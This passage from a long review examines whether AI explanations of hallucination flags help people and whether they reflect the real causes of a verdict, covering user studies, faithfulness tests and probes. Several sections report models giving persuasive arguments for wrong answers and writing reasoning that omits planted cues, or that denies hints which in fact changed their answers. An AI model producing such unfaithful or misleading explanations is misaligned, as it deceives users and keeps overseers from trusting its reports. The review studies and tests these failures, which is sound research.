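|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the abstract, traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers, whether or not the answers are right. The table only partly supports this. The one-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points. The traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points but did not change acceptance of wrong ones, so they reduced under-reliance without increasing over-reliance.

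Each figure comes from about 100 judgments by 25 people, and the main text reports no significance tests. By a rough calculation, two rows would have to differ by about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and none of the differences in the last column come close. The two-sided arguments had the best result on wrong answers, as they did after a wrong explanation in the 2023 experiment, but this is weak support on its own.

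Palod and colleagues define "false trust" differently from over-reliance, as the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong:

$$\text{False trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

If right and wrong answers are equally common, wrong answers make up 58.0 / (58.0 + 74.0), or 43.9%, of those people accepted with the one-sided argument. With no explanation, the share is higher, at 47.3%. People in that group accepted fewer wrong answers, but they also accepted fewer right ones, which makes the denominator smaller. By this measure, every kind of explanation was better than none.

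People were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. They said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning traces, but a different model had written the argument after the answer was given. People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, yet they judged 56% correctly in the first case and 67% in the second.

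### Explanations written to defend a wrong answer

A model told to defend a verdict can make a good case for it even when it is false. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, call an explanation adversarially helpful if it makes a wrong answer look right. They took 500 commonsense questions, picked a plausible wrong answer to each, and told models to convince the reader that the wrong answer was definitely correct. For example, GPT-3.5 argued that what the government sometimes has too much of is "trouble", while the dataset's answer is "control".

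Crowdworkers rated how convincing the wrong answers were on a scale of 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanations. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, but only from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's. All three increases were statistically significant. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the average ratings before any explanation differed by up to 0.78 points between the three tests, more than any of the explanations changed them.

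The raters gave these GPT-4 explanations an average of 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. When GPT-4 Turbo classified the explanations by persuasive technique, it found selective evidence in 79% of them. An explanation can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true.

The instruction to convince people was unusually strong. But the large model in Hu, Xu and colleagues' two-stage detector also generated arguments for many false alarms, so a reviewer could receive a false alarm with a persuasive explanation supporting it.

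### Evidence on the same screen

Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, recruited 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, every participant saw a true-or-false prediction from Qwen2.5 14B, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened the documents behind the prediction. Half of the predictions were correct, and the certainty was above 50% for half of the correct predictions and half of the incorrect ones.

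One group received no further explanation. A second received reasons for the verdict, such as a quotation saying that a windmill on a good site could, within three years, generate as much energy as it took to build. A third received reasons for the model's certainty, which described where the evidence agreed or conflicted. The researchers expected these descriptions to reduce over-reliance. They lightly edited the explanations, which always agreed with the prediction.

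| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong predictions used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| People who opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the predictions. The model's certainty had a significant effect, with people using 63% of the high-certainty predictions and 47% of the others. Some people found the reasons for the certainty confusing. In the windmill example, the explanation treated the same headline both as contradicting the claim and as agreeing with part of its wording.

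Across all three groups, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies, in which people followed links to outside sources only 10–28% of the time. Having the documents on the same page probably helped. But participants may not have read the documents carefully after opening them, and those who received an explanation checked less. Their decisions were still no worse, perhaps because the explanations pointed them to the right part of the evidence.

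Two features of the design limit what these results show. Everyone could open the documents, so the study can't show how much the documents reduced over-reliance. People also chose between using the prediction and doing more research, instead of judging the claim true or false. Someone who was unsure could choose more research, so leaving a correct prediction unused is a milder form of under-reliance than rejecting it.

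The researchers chose these options after trying out the task with a few people. When they asked for a true-or-false judgment without a time limit, people often read the documents and ignored the model. They saw this in only three sessions, but it suggests that people may rely less on a model's verdict when they can easily check the facts themselves.

### A task where explanations helped

Explanations clearly improved decisions in one of the experiments with university students in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). (This paper is unrelated to *LM vs LM*, whose first author is also named Cohen.) Eighty students each answered ten multiple-choice logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 answered six of the ten correctly. One group of 20 students saw only ChatGPT-5's answers. The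 other three groups, also of 20, saw the answers with ChatGPT-5's own explanations, a human expert's explanations, or ChatGPT-5's probability for each option.

| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
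| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations reduced under-reliance and helped people recover from its mistakes. Students with these explanations were the only group to beat the model's own accuracy of 60%. The gain over the answer alone was 24 percentage points, and this comparison isolates the effect of the explanation better than the 2023 experiment could.

Recovery still stayed below half, at 47.5%. "Corrected" means that the student rejected the model's wrong answer and chose the right one. The remaining 52.5% is therefore an upper limit on over-reliance, since it also includes students who switched to another wrong option. The statistics for recovery also need some caution because the paper prints exactly the same test result for recovery and accuracy, and at least one of them is probably a mistake.

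The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after also seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the answer, and 48.8% with the explanation added. Average confidence barely changed with the answer, but the explanation raised it from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

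A second puzzle experiment split 100 students into groups. Those who saw explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers, while those who saw probabilities from another model corrected 37.5%. The differences among the groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference is probably due to how hard the answers were to check. An LSAT question is short and contains everything needed to solve it, so a student can check in seconds whether an explanation misstates the argument. The people in the 2023 experiment who saw only an explanation had no source to compare it with, so they could notice a contradiction but not an invented fact. On the engineering exam, checking an answer required mathematics or science that most participants could not do.

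Palod and colleagues also asked people how well they knew each problem. Among those who saw only the answer, people who said they immediately knew the solution judged the AI correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for people who could not solve the problem. Among those who saw a reasoning trace, accuracy was higher (59%) for people who could not solve the problem but lower (64%) for people who knew the solution. The groups are small, but explanations are presumably less useful to someone who can already check the answer.

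Explanations can still fail to help when people have the relevant material in front of them. They did not help with the visual puzzles, which were fully visible. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this was because people had to translate sentences into shapes and positions, while an LSAT explanation and its question are both in words. In the 2023 experiment, people with both the paragraphs and the explanation still accepted 57% of the wrong verdicts. They had about 1,900 words to read per claim, and for nearly a fifth of the claims the paragraphs lacked some of the necessary evidence. ChatGPT worked from the same paragraphs, and its accuracy fell from 80% to 68% when they were incomplete, so its explanations were less reliable when people were also less able to check them.

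The studies also used different models and participants. ChatGPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-3.5, and its explanations of wrong answers may have made the faulty step easier to see. A stronger model could also make its errors more persuasive, so this advantage may not carry over to other tasks. Cohen and colleagues warn that their experiments can't isolate any single cause, because the LSAT and puzzle studies differed in the task, the model, the explanations and the probabilities.

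### Showing a question-answer record

None of these studies tested question-answer records, so any advice on how to display them is an inference. If easy verification matters most, a record based on a source should help reviewers more than a paragraph of reasons. A row that shows the answer from each text and the relevant source sentence gives the reviewer only one line to check.

A quotation can also make a bad row more convincing, as it did for some people in the 2023 experiment. In the bridge audit, the quoted sentence about September was genuine but referred to the approach road. The display should therefore show the surrounding text, preferably without a click, because people who received explanations in the study by Warren and colleagues opened fewer documents. It should also name the source. That study omitted source names to avoid bias, and some people then treated statistics as a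 sign that a document was credible.

Reviewers should also be able to see rows without an answer and claims that the detector never checked. In *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) studied how professional fact-checkers use automated tools and found that fact-checkers need explanations that refer to specific evidence and highlight uncertainty and missing information.

Records that a model produces from memory, as in Chain-of-Verification, may expose a contradiction, which is what mainly helped people reject wrong explanations in 2023. But when the answers agree, the reviewer is in much the same position as the people who saw only ChatGPT's explanation. A neat table of consistent answers could increase over-reliance, though none of these studies tested that.

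How often the detector is right also affects which display is best. Let *p* be the share of verdicts that are right. With the accuracies from the 2023 experiment, expected accuracy is

$$A_{\text{explanation}} = 0.87p + 0.35(1-p)$$

$$A_{\text{paragraphs}} = 0.79p + 0.54(1-p)$$

People do better on average with the explanation when *p* is above about 0.70, and with the paragraphs when it is below that. In the cardiology audit, 46.9% of the flags were right, which would give about 59% accuracy with explanations and 66% with paragraphs. This assumes that reviewers would treat medical flags the way crowdworkers treated trivia claims. Reviewers who knew that half of the flags were false alarms would probably be more skeptical. A clinic might also care much more about one kind of mistake than the other.

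## Testing whether the stated reason produced the flag

Only an experiment can show whether a stated reason produced the flag. The experimenter changes one thing, such as a sentence in the trace or a figure in the text, and checks whether the flag changes.

### Two causal orders

When a detector compares answers, as in the council example, the evidence produces the record and the record produces the flag. A post-hoc explanation comes after something about the text has already produced the flag, which might be the evidence or only the length of a sentence.

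| What someone changes | Flag computed from a record | Flag explained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An answer in the record, or a sentence in the explanation | The flag can change | The flag stays |
| The whole trace, by deleting it | The program has nothing to compute a flag from | The flag stays |
| The error in the text, before running the detector again | The flag clears if the new answers match | The flag clears only if the error caused it |

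A record explains the flag, but it doesn't show why the question writer asked about the cost rather than the start date, or why the answering model took "£2.1 million" from the minutes. The model may have used the sentence about the bridge, or it may have copied the only amount on the page, and the record would look the same in either case. A developer could find out which by adding a second amount to the minutes and running the model again.

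Reasoning that a model writes before its verdict could belong to either order, depending on whether the verdict made use of it.

### A score that comes before the reasons

The detector in *HIVE* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026) gives its reasons too late for them to affect its score. It checks short answers from diffusion language models, which revise a whole text over many steps instead of adding one token after another. A hallucination here is an answer that is wrong or can't be confirmed against the known correct answers. The detector, a version of Qwen2.5 7B, reads the question, the answer and some of the answering model's internal activations, which Zhao and colleagues call hidden evidence. It then writes a decision (0 for hallucinated, 1 for correct), an error type, a list of the activations it received, and a one-sentence rationale.

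The score comes from the point at which the detector writes the decision:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0} + e^{z_1}}$$

Here *z*₀ and *z*₁ are the model's raw scores for writing 0 and 1. If *z*₀ is 2 and *z*₁ is 0, the hallucination score is about 0.88, regardless of what the model then writes in the rationale.

One training example asks for the sister of Castor and Pollux, and the answer wrongly names their mother, Leda. The rationale begins "Based on the provided hidden evidence" and gives "Leda (or Leta)" as the likely error. But software assembled this sentence, using suspect words from a judge model that had seen the correct answers but not the activations. The detector therefore learns to attribute the judge's findings to the hidden evidence.

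The activations do affect the score. In one test, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.909 to 0.857 when Zhao and colleagues removed them. That drop overstates their contribution, because the detector had been trained with them. A separate detector trained without them reached 0.892.

Two people also checked the automatic labels for 120 answers, and their final judgments matched 92.5% of the correctness labels. Zhao and colleagues say this audit does not show that the rationales are faithful to the hidden evidence. They describe the rationales as auxiliary diagnostics, not validated causal explanations.

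A high "faithfulness" score from a judge wouldn't establish that the stated reason produced the flag either. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) explains why models give hallucinated answers, not why a detector flags them. A language model rated each explanation's faithfulness after seeing the prompt, the answer, the correct label and the explanation. The paper's new method averaged 0.71, and the best alternative averaged 0.59. But the judge had no access to the model's internals, so its ratings are closer to a measure of plausibility.

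### Altering the trace

The most direct test is to change the detector's reasoning and compute the verdict again. Suppose a detector writes in its reasoning that the minutes give £2.1 million, then flags the summary as hallucinated. A tester changes the figure in the reasoning to £3.1 million, which matches the summary, and lets the model continue from there. If the verdict switches to "supported", it depended on that sentence. If the verdict stays the same, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have gone back to the minutes and used the original figure, or the reasoning may never have affected the verdict.

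Lanham, Brauner and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied tests of this kind to Claude models. *Chain of thought* is the usual name for reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four changes that they made:

- They had the model answer early, without the reasoning. If the answer is the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary.
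- They inserted mistakes. An answer that depends on the reasoning should often change.
- They reworded the reasoning but kept its meaning. The answer should stay the same unless the exact wording carries hidden information.
- They replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer survives, the content of the reasoning wasn't needed.

Lanham and colleagues found that the extent of post-hoc reasoning varied widely between tasks and often increased with more capable models. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports the opposite trend for larger models. Lanham and colleagues tested models from 2023, so the trend with capability may be different now. They also found evidence against the idea that reasoning helps only by giving the model more computing time, or through information hidden in its phrasing.

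Deleting a reasoning step from the text leaves what the model has learned unchanged. Tutek and colleagues therefore proposed a different version of the test in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), they make the model unlearn a step and then check whether its prediction changes.

A model writes a post-hoc explanation after it gives its verdict, so a developer can't recompute the original verdict from the explanation. The developer could show the model an altered explanation and ask for a new verdict, but that would test how the explanation affects the new verdict, not whether the stated reason produced the original flag.

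### Repairing the cited error

One test that does work for post-hoc explanations is to correct the error the explanation cites and rerun the detector. Some flags will clear even if the cited error didn't cause them, because any edit can push a score below the threshold. The test therefore needs a control, such as correcting an error that the explanation doesn't mention.

Suppose that a detector flags 100 sentences, and reviewers confirm that each contains exactly two errors, a wrong cost and a wrong date. Each explanation cites only one of them. The tester makes three new versions of every sentence, with the cited error repaired, the uncited error repaired, or both repaired. These are invented results:

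| Which repair clears the flag | Flags | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cited error | 55 | The explanation names the decisive error |
| Either error by itself | 15 | The flag needed both errors, or almost any edit would have cleared it |
| Only the uncited error | 5 | The explanation names the wrong error |
| Neither by itself, but both together | 10 | Each error was enough to cause the flag |
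| No repair | 15 | Something other than the two errors keeps the flag in place |

Repairing the cited error clears 70 flags (55 + 15), so without a control the explanations would look 70% faithful. Repairing the uncited error clears 20, a difference of 50 points that depends on which error the explanation cited.

The 70% figure can also be too low. In the ten cases that need both repairs, the cited error was a real cause, but the other error kept the flag in place after the first repair. The explanations name a real cause in 65 to 80 cases, depending on how one counts the 15 flags that either repair clears, and they clearly fail to name one in 20.

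The tester should also run the unchanged sentences again. If four flags disappear without any edit, a difference of four between two kinds of repair means little.

A successful repair shows that the cited detail mattered, but not that the detector compared it with the cited evidence. A detector might flag £3.1 million because the amount seems high for a bridge repair, while its explanation cites the £2.1 million in the minutes. The tester can check this by changing the figure in the minutes to £3.1 million and leaving the summary unchanged. If the detector compares the two figures, the flag should clear.

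In 2024, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy used altered texts to test language models' self-explanations, though on tasks other than hallucination detection. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, summarizes their result as low faithfulness across models.

### Planting a cue

An explanation can name one real cause and leave out another. To look for omissions, a tester adds a cue that shouldn't affect the verdict, finds the verdicts that change, and checks whether their explanations mention the cue.

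Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10 of 100 supported sentences. The tester then adds the cue "Another checker flagged this sentence" to every prompt, and the detector flags 40, including the original ten. If repeated runs without the cue keep flagging about the same ten sentences, the cue caused the other 30 flags. If the detector's explanations for 27 of those 30 flags cite only supposed errors in the sentence, they omit the cue that changed the verdict.

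In 2023, Turpin and colleagues made this method well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They suggested a wrong answer in the prompt or reordered the options of multiple-choice questions. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, these cues could change a model's answer without a corresponding change in its stated reasoning. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) adds that accuracy could drop significantly and that the models' reasoning often justified the wrong answers.

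Training models to reason at length before they answer has not removed the problem. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which such models wrote that they saw no hints in a question, even though the hints demonstrably affected their answers. Arcuschin and colleagues reported in 2025 that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted hint. *Lie to Me*, however, cites evidence that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the text it shows users.

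None of these experiments tested hallucination detectors, and planting a cue shows only how models handle that cue. *Lie to Me* distinguishes such hint tests from the broader question of whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful in ordinary use.

An explanation that omits a cue that affected the verdict is incomplete, but it can still name a real cause. For example, an ambiguous date may have raised a sentence's score to just below the threshold before the cue raised it past, and the explanation may mention only the date. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a related claim in its subtitle, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model can also mention a cue that had no effect on its verdict.

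### Changing the framing

A tester can also keep all the facts and change only how the prompt presents them. For example, a detector could check the same summary twice, labeled once as "written by an experienced clerk" and once as "written by an AI system". The minutes support both versions equally. If the detector flags only the AI-labeled version and its explanation mentions only the cost, the explanation leaves out the label's influence. If it flags both, the label didn't decide the verdict, but the length of the sentence still could have.

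Szeider ran a framing test on models' reports about their own state, not on hallucination flags. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new demand. The models did not know the task was impossible. With every action, they had to describe their "current processing state" and rate it from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

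In one condition, the models could also use a tool described as clearing internal caches and resetting them to a neutral state. In the control condition, they had a tool that reported whether the system was working. Neither tool changed the task. Each model did ten runs in each condition, and none of the 200 runs, including those in follow-up experiments, succeeded. The table shows the average change in the rating between a tool use and the next action.

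| Model | Reset tool | Neutral tool | *p*-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | below 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | 0.03 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | 0.05 |

Overall, the rating fell by 1.17 points after a model used the reset tool. The neutral tool is an important control because a model might use any tool when its rating is at a peak, and the rating would then tend to fall anyway. Szeider concludes that all four models fail the test, but this is doubtful for GPT-5.1. Its ratings fell after the reset tool, but not significantly more than after the neutral one. They averaged only about 2 when it used the reset tool, so they had little room to fall.

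A falling rating may still be faithful. The prompt was about the models' processing state, and the models could not detect that the reset did nothing. Szeider accepts that the description may have changed something inside the models, which they then reported correctly, much as a placebo can reduce the pain that a patient reports. The data can't distinguish this from a report that merely fits the description. Either way, the rating is a poor guide to progress on the task.

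In a follow-up experiment whose results are harder to explain away, Szeider told the models to rate only their progress on the task and to treat words such as "baseline" as cosmetic. Gemini and Grok still lowered their ratings significantly after the reset, although they had made no progress. Claude never used the tool under this instruction, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

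Szeider suggests the same test for confidence reports, with a message such as "calibration complete" that changes nothing. A developer could try this on a detector that states its confidence in each flag. If the stated confidence rises after the message, reviewers shouldn't use it to decide which flags to check.

### Shortcuts in the question

An explanation may cite facts even when the flag is based on a shortcut, a feature that tends to accompany errors in a dataset without being an error itself. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) looked for shortcuts in the questions used to test systems that predict, before Llama 3 8B writes an answer, whether that answer will be wrong.

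If Llama is good at science and bad at history, such a system can do well just by recognizing history questions. It can also learn that yes-or-no questions are safer, because a guess is right half the time. Incomplete answer keys add to the problem by labeling some correct answers as hallucinations. One dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so it would count "mathematics" as a hallucination.

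Seo and colleagues tested how well the questions alone predict Llama's errors. They gave the questions to a model with only 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on its output. The small model has no access to Llama and presumably knows few of the answers, so the classifier must rely mainly on features such as topic and question type. The classifier's AUROC was still between 0.667 and 0.826 on six datasets.

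They compared this with a probe, a small classifier that reads Llama's internal activations. Subtracting the question-only AUROC from the probe's gives their estimate of what the probe learns from Llama itself. These are the results for ParaRel, a set of factual questions:

| Test questions | Probe | Question only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topics as in training | 0.8876 | 0.8261 | 0.0615 |
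| New topics | 0.7034 | 0.5755 | 0.1279 |

The difference shows how much the probe adds to the question, but not what information the probe uses. A probe could reach 0.8876 without relying on the topic. The sharp drop on new topics is better evidence that this probe relied on it, though prediction is usually harder on unfamiliar material anyway.

The systems in this study wrote no reasons. Suppose a developer adds a language model to explain each flag, and it writes, "Flagged because the treaty dates from 1848, not 1847." The date may be wrong even if the flag appeared because the question was about history. A repair test would expose the mismatch, because correcting the date wouldn't change the topic and the flag would remain. In this study, correcting the date couldn't change the flag, because the system produced it before Llama gave a date.

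### Shortcuts in the trace

Many detectors read a model's reasoning along with its answer, and their flags may seem to be about the reasoning when they depend mainly on the answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on hallucination detectors. Five models each wrote ten responses to problems in mathematics, science, causal reasoning and the tracking of swapped objects. A hallucination here is essentially a wrong final answer.

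The researchers altered the responses in two ways. FORCE replaces every final answer with the correct one and leaves the reasoning unchanged. REMOVE deletes the steps that state the answer. In both cases, they kept the original labels and measured whether the detectors could still identify the responses that were originally correct. A detector that judges the reasoning should be able to do this.

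| Detector | Problems and model | AUROC with FORCE | AUROC with REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Object tracking, Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| RACE | Graduate-level science, Gemma 3 27B | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Semantic negentropy | Mathematics, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| TRACT | Graduate-level science, Gemma 3 27B | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| TRACT | Object tracking, Nova Pro | 0.45 | 0.45 |

RACE combines several signals, including whether the reasoning fits the answer and whether different responses use similar reasoning. Its results changed greatly depending on how the final answer was treated. Semantic negentropy, a variant of semantic entropy, measures disagreement between answers. Its 0.50 isn't surprising, because FORCE makes all ten final answers identical.

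A detector that checks only the final answer should clear a response once someone has corrected that answer, so clearing it doesn't make the detector bad at catching wrong answers. FORCE exposes a problem when an explanation attributes the flag to a faulty reasoning step, because that step is still there after the correction. FORCE resembles a repair test in this way, though the study measured how well detectors ranked responses, not how many individual flags cleared.

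TRACT, the researchers' own detector, uses only the style of the reasoning and never checks whether a step is correct. It counts question marks, measures whether hedging words become more frequent, tracks the length of steps, and compares the vocabulary of the ten responses. Its scores barely change between FORCE and REMOVE, largely because it is designed to ignore the steps that announce the answer. On object tracking with Nova Pro, it was consistently worse than chance.

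Still, TRACT often did better than the established detectors on the altered responses, so style alone can predict errors reasonably well. A faithful explanation of a TRACT flag would be something like "the hedging increased towards the end", which would not help a reviewer find the wrong step.

Zollicoffer and colleagues describe FORCE and REMOVE as necessary but not sufficient checks. TRACT shows that a detector can pass both without following the logic at all.

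### Do these tests suit self-explanations?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for language models' self-explanations. They also doubt that self-explanations are faithful, for three reasons. A model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without any information about that process (introspection experiments offer evidence on how far this is true). Asking for an explanation can change the answer. Models also tend to agree with their users and to invent facts, so a coherent reason may have little to do with the real cause of the answer.

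Most of the tests they criticize change the input and watch the output. Such tests rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, and Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three fail for language models:

- Models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But one model can give different answers and explanations when it receives exactly the same input twice, so a single run proves little.
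- A model treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning about them is similar. But removing a comma can change a model's output, so an edit may change a verdict for reasons unrelated to its meaning.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Testers therefore remove the words that an explanation cites and expect the prediction to change. But a model may fall back on what it learned in training, and can go on predicting a sentiment after every emotional word has gone.

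Removing words can make a text so unnatural that the model refuses to answer. Artificial replacement texts, such as the counterfactuals in Madsen and colleagues' study, may contain patterns that let a model pass the test without revealing what it relied on.

These are good reasons to distrust a single edit and a single run. The HIVE experiment shows the risk, because removing the activations from a detector trained with them lowered its AUROC about three times as much as training one without them. But the objections are mostly reasons to use better controls, and much of the paper's own advice is about what a test should account for. Repeated runs show how often a flag changes by itself. The control repair shows how often a small edit clears a flag regardless of what the explanation cites. Replacing a wrong figure with the right one also leaves a normal sentence, while deleting the figure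 may not.

The objection about knowledge from training is weaker. If an explanation attributes the verdict to a particular word, but removing the word leaves the verdict unchanged, the word was not necessary. Herrewijnen and colleagues say that such a result can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation. The hard cases have more than one sufficient cause, like the ten invented flags that cleared only after both repairs. None of the objections affects the last step of a QAGS record, which calculates a score from the matches between answers using simple arithmetic.

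The paper proposes judging self-explanations by whether they are actionable as well as faithful. An actionable explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. For example, a model could put a technical explanation into plain words, or present arguments for and against a diagnosis and leave the decision to a doctor. Herrewijnen and colleagues insist that actionability complements faithfulness but can't replace it, because "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

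That is too strong for hallucination flags, and it is hard to reconcile with their advice to treat self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, because an argument can be sound whether or not it caused the verdict. In the council case, people could safely use the unfaithful explanation to correct the summary, but not to judge what the detector checks.

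## Whether models can report the internal states behind a flag

A detector's explanation for a flag may describe the detector itself, as in "I flagged this because I was unsure." Correcting an error in the text can't test this explanation, because it refers to an internal state of the model. Any such state would have to be present in the model's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes each token. Researchers can read and change activations, so they can check a model's reports about itself against what happens inside it.

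### Asking a model and reading its activations

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find false details in long texts and compared the probes with simply asking the model. They counted a name, date, citation or similar detail as a hallucination if it was false or a web search could not confirm it. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web and labeled the details. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 84%, so the labels contain some errors.

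The simplest probe gives each token *i* a score between 0 and 1:

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

Here *h*ᵢ is the list of activations for the token at one layer, *w* is the probe's list of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant, and *σ* maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. A detail gets the score of its highest-scoring token. If the tokens of "born in 2002" score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the detail scores 0.7. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small changes to the model's layers.

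The researchers tested direct questioning by quoting a sentence from the model's own response and asking the model whether the sentence contained a hallucination. The verification questions in Chain-of-Verification don't ask for this verdict directly. The table gives AUROCs for two Llama models, and its short answers are responses to trivia questions.

| Method | Short answers | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
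| Asking the model | 0.81–0.89 | 0.58–0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.81–0.91 | 0.71–0.72 |
| Linear probe | 0.92–0.95 | 0.85–0.87 |
| LoRA probe | 0.97–0.98 | 0.89–0.90 |

The long-text figures are not quite comparable, because the models judged only whole sentences whose details were all sound or all hallucinated, while the other methods scored single details. Even so, 0.58 is close to guessing. Training the models to answer the question correctly helped only slightly, so a badly worded question is probably not the main problem. The larger model did better than the smaller one, and both date from 2024, so current models may well do better.

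The LoRA probes also make errors in long texts, where they caught about 70% of the hallucinated details at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones.

A high probe score may not mean that the model knows a detail is false and fails to admit it. In the same study, Obeso and colleagues also ran each model's probe on texts that other models had written, and the AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own texts. When Llama processes a text by Mistral, Llama's activations contain no direct record of how unsure Mistral was while writing, so the probe must be using something about how the reading model processes the text. This is useful for detection, but a high score does not show that the writer was unsure.

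### Correctness or the model's opinion of it

Even a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers may learn to detect whether the model judges an answer correct, rather than whether it is correct. A model usually endorses its correct answers and rejects its wrong ones, so tests on ordinary answers would hardly reveal the difference.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated an answer's correctness from the model's own judgement of it by looking at cases where the two conflict. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors, then judged whether their answers were correct. In one illustration, a model wrongly answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and gives a probability of 0.86 that this is right. Lu took the activations from the end of the answer, before asking the model to judge it.

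An invented example with a single activation shows how the confusion arises:

| Answer | Model's judgment | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Endorses it | 4 |
| Correct | Rejects it | −2 |
| Wrong | Endorses it | 2 |
| Wrong | Rejects it | −4 |

Correct answers average 1 and wrong ones average −1, so a probe would learn that higher values mean "correct". But the probe would rank the wrong answer that the model endorses above the correct answer that the model rejects, because the model's judgment affects the activation more than correctness does.

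To measure the two influences, Lu averaged the activations in each of the four groups and calculated

$$W_{\text{judgment}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\big], \qquad W_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\big]$$

where *μ*_A to *μ*_D are the averages for the four rows of the table, from top to bottom. In the example, the difference associated with the model's judgment is 6 and the one associated with correctness is 2.

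Lu then fitted both measures on one subject and tested them on conflicting cases from the other. In all four models, the judgment measure still ranked answers by the model's judgment. The correctness measure did worse than chance at ranking them by correctness. A simple contrast between correct and wrong answers, fitted without the model's judgments, also followed those judgments in all eight comparisons.

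The study used only confident judgments, on questions the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so it can't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use. It also did not test the probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on long texts. But it gives good reason to doubt that a probe detects truth just because it works on several subjects. A flag from such a probe may instead mean that the model would reject its own answer. In that case, "the model doubted this" would be a more faithful explanation than "this is false", and the probe would miss errors that the model confidently endorses.

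### What makes a report introspective

If the state is there for a probe to read, the model might also be able to report it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four criteria for calling such a report introspective. Applied to "I was unsure", they are:

- **Accuracy:** the model really was in a state of uncertainty.
- **Grounding:** the report depends on that state, so a different state would have led to a different report.
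- **Internality:** the influence runs through the activations, not through text the model has already produced. A model that reads "possibly" in its own answer and concludes that it was unsure does not meet this criterion.
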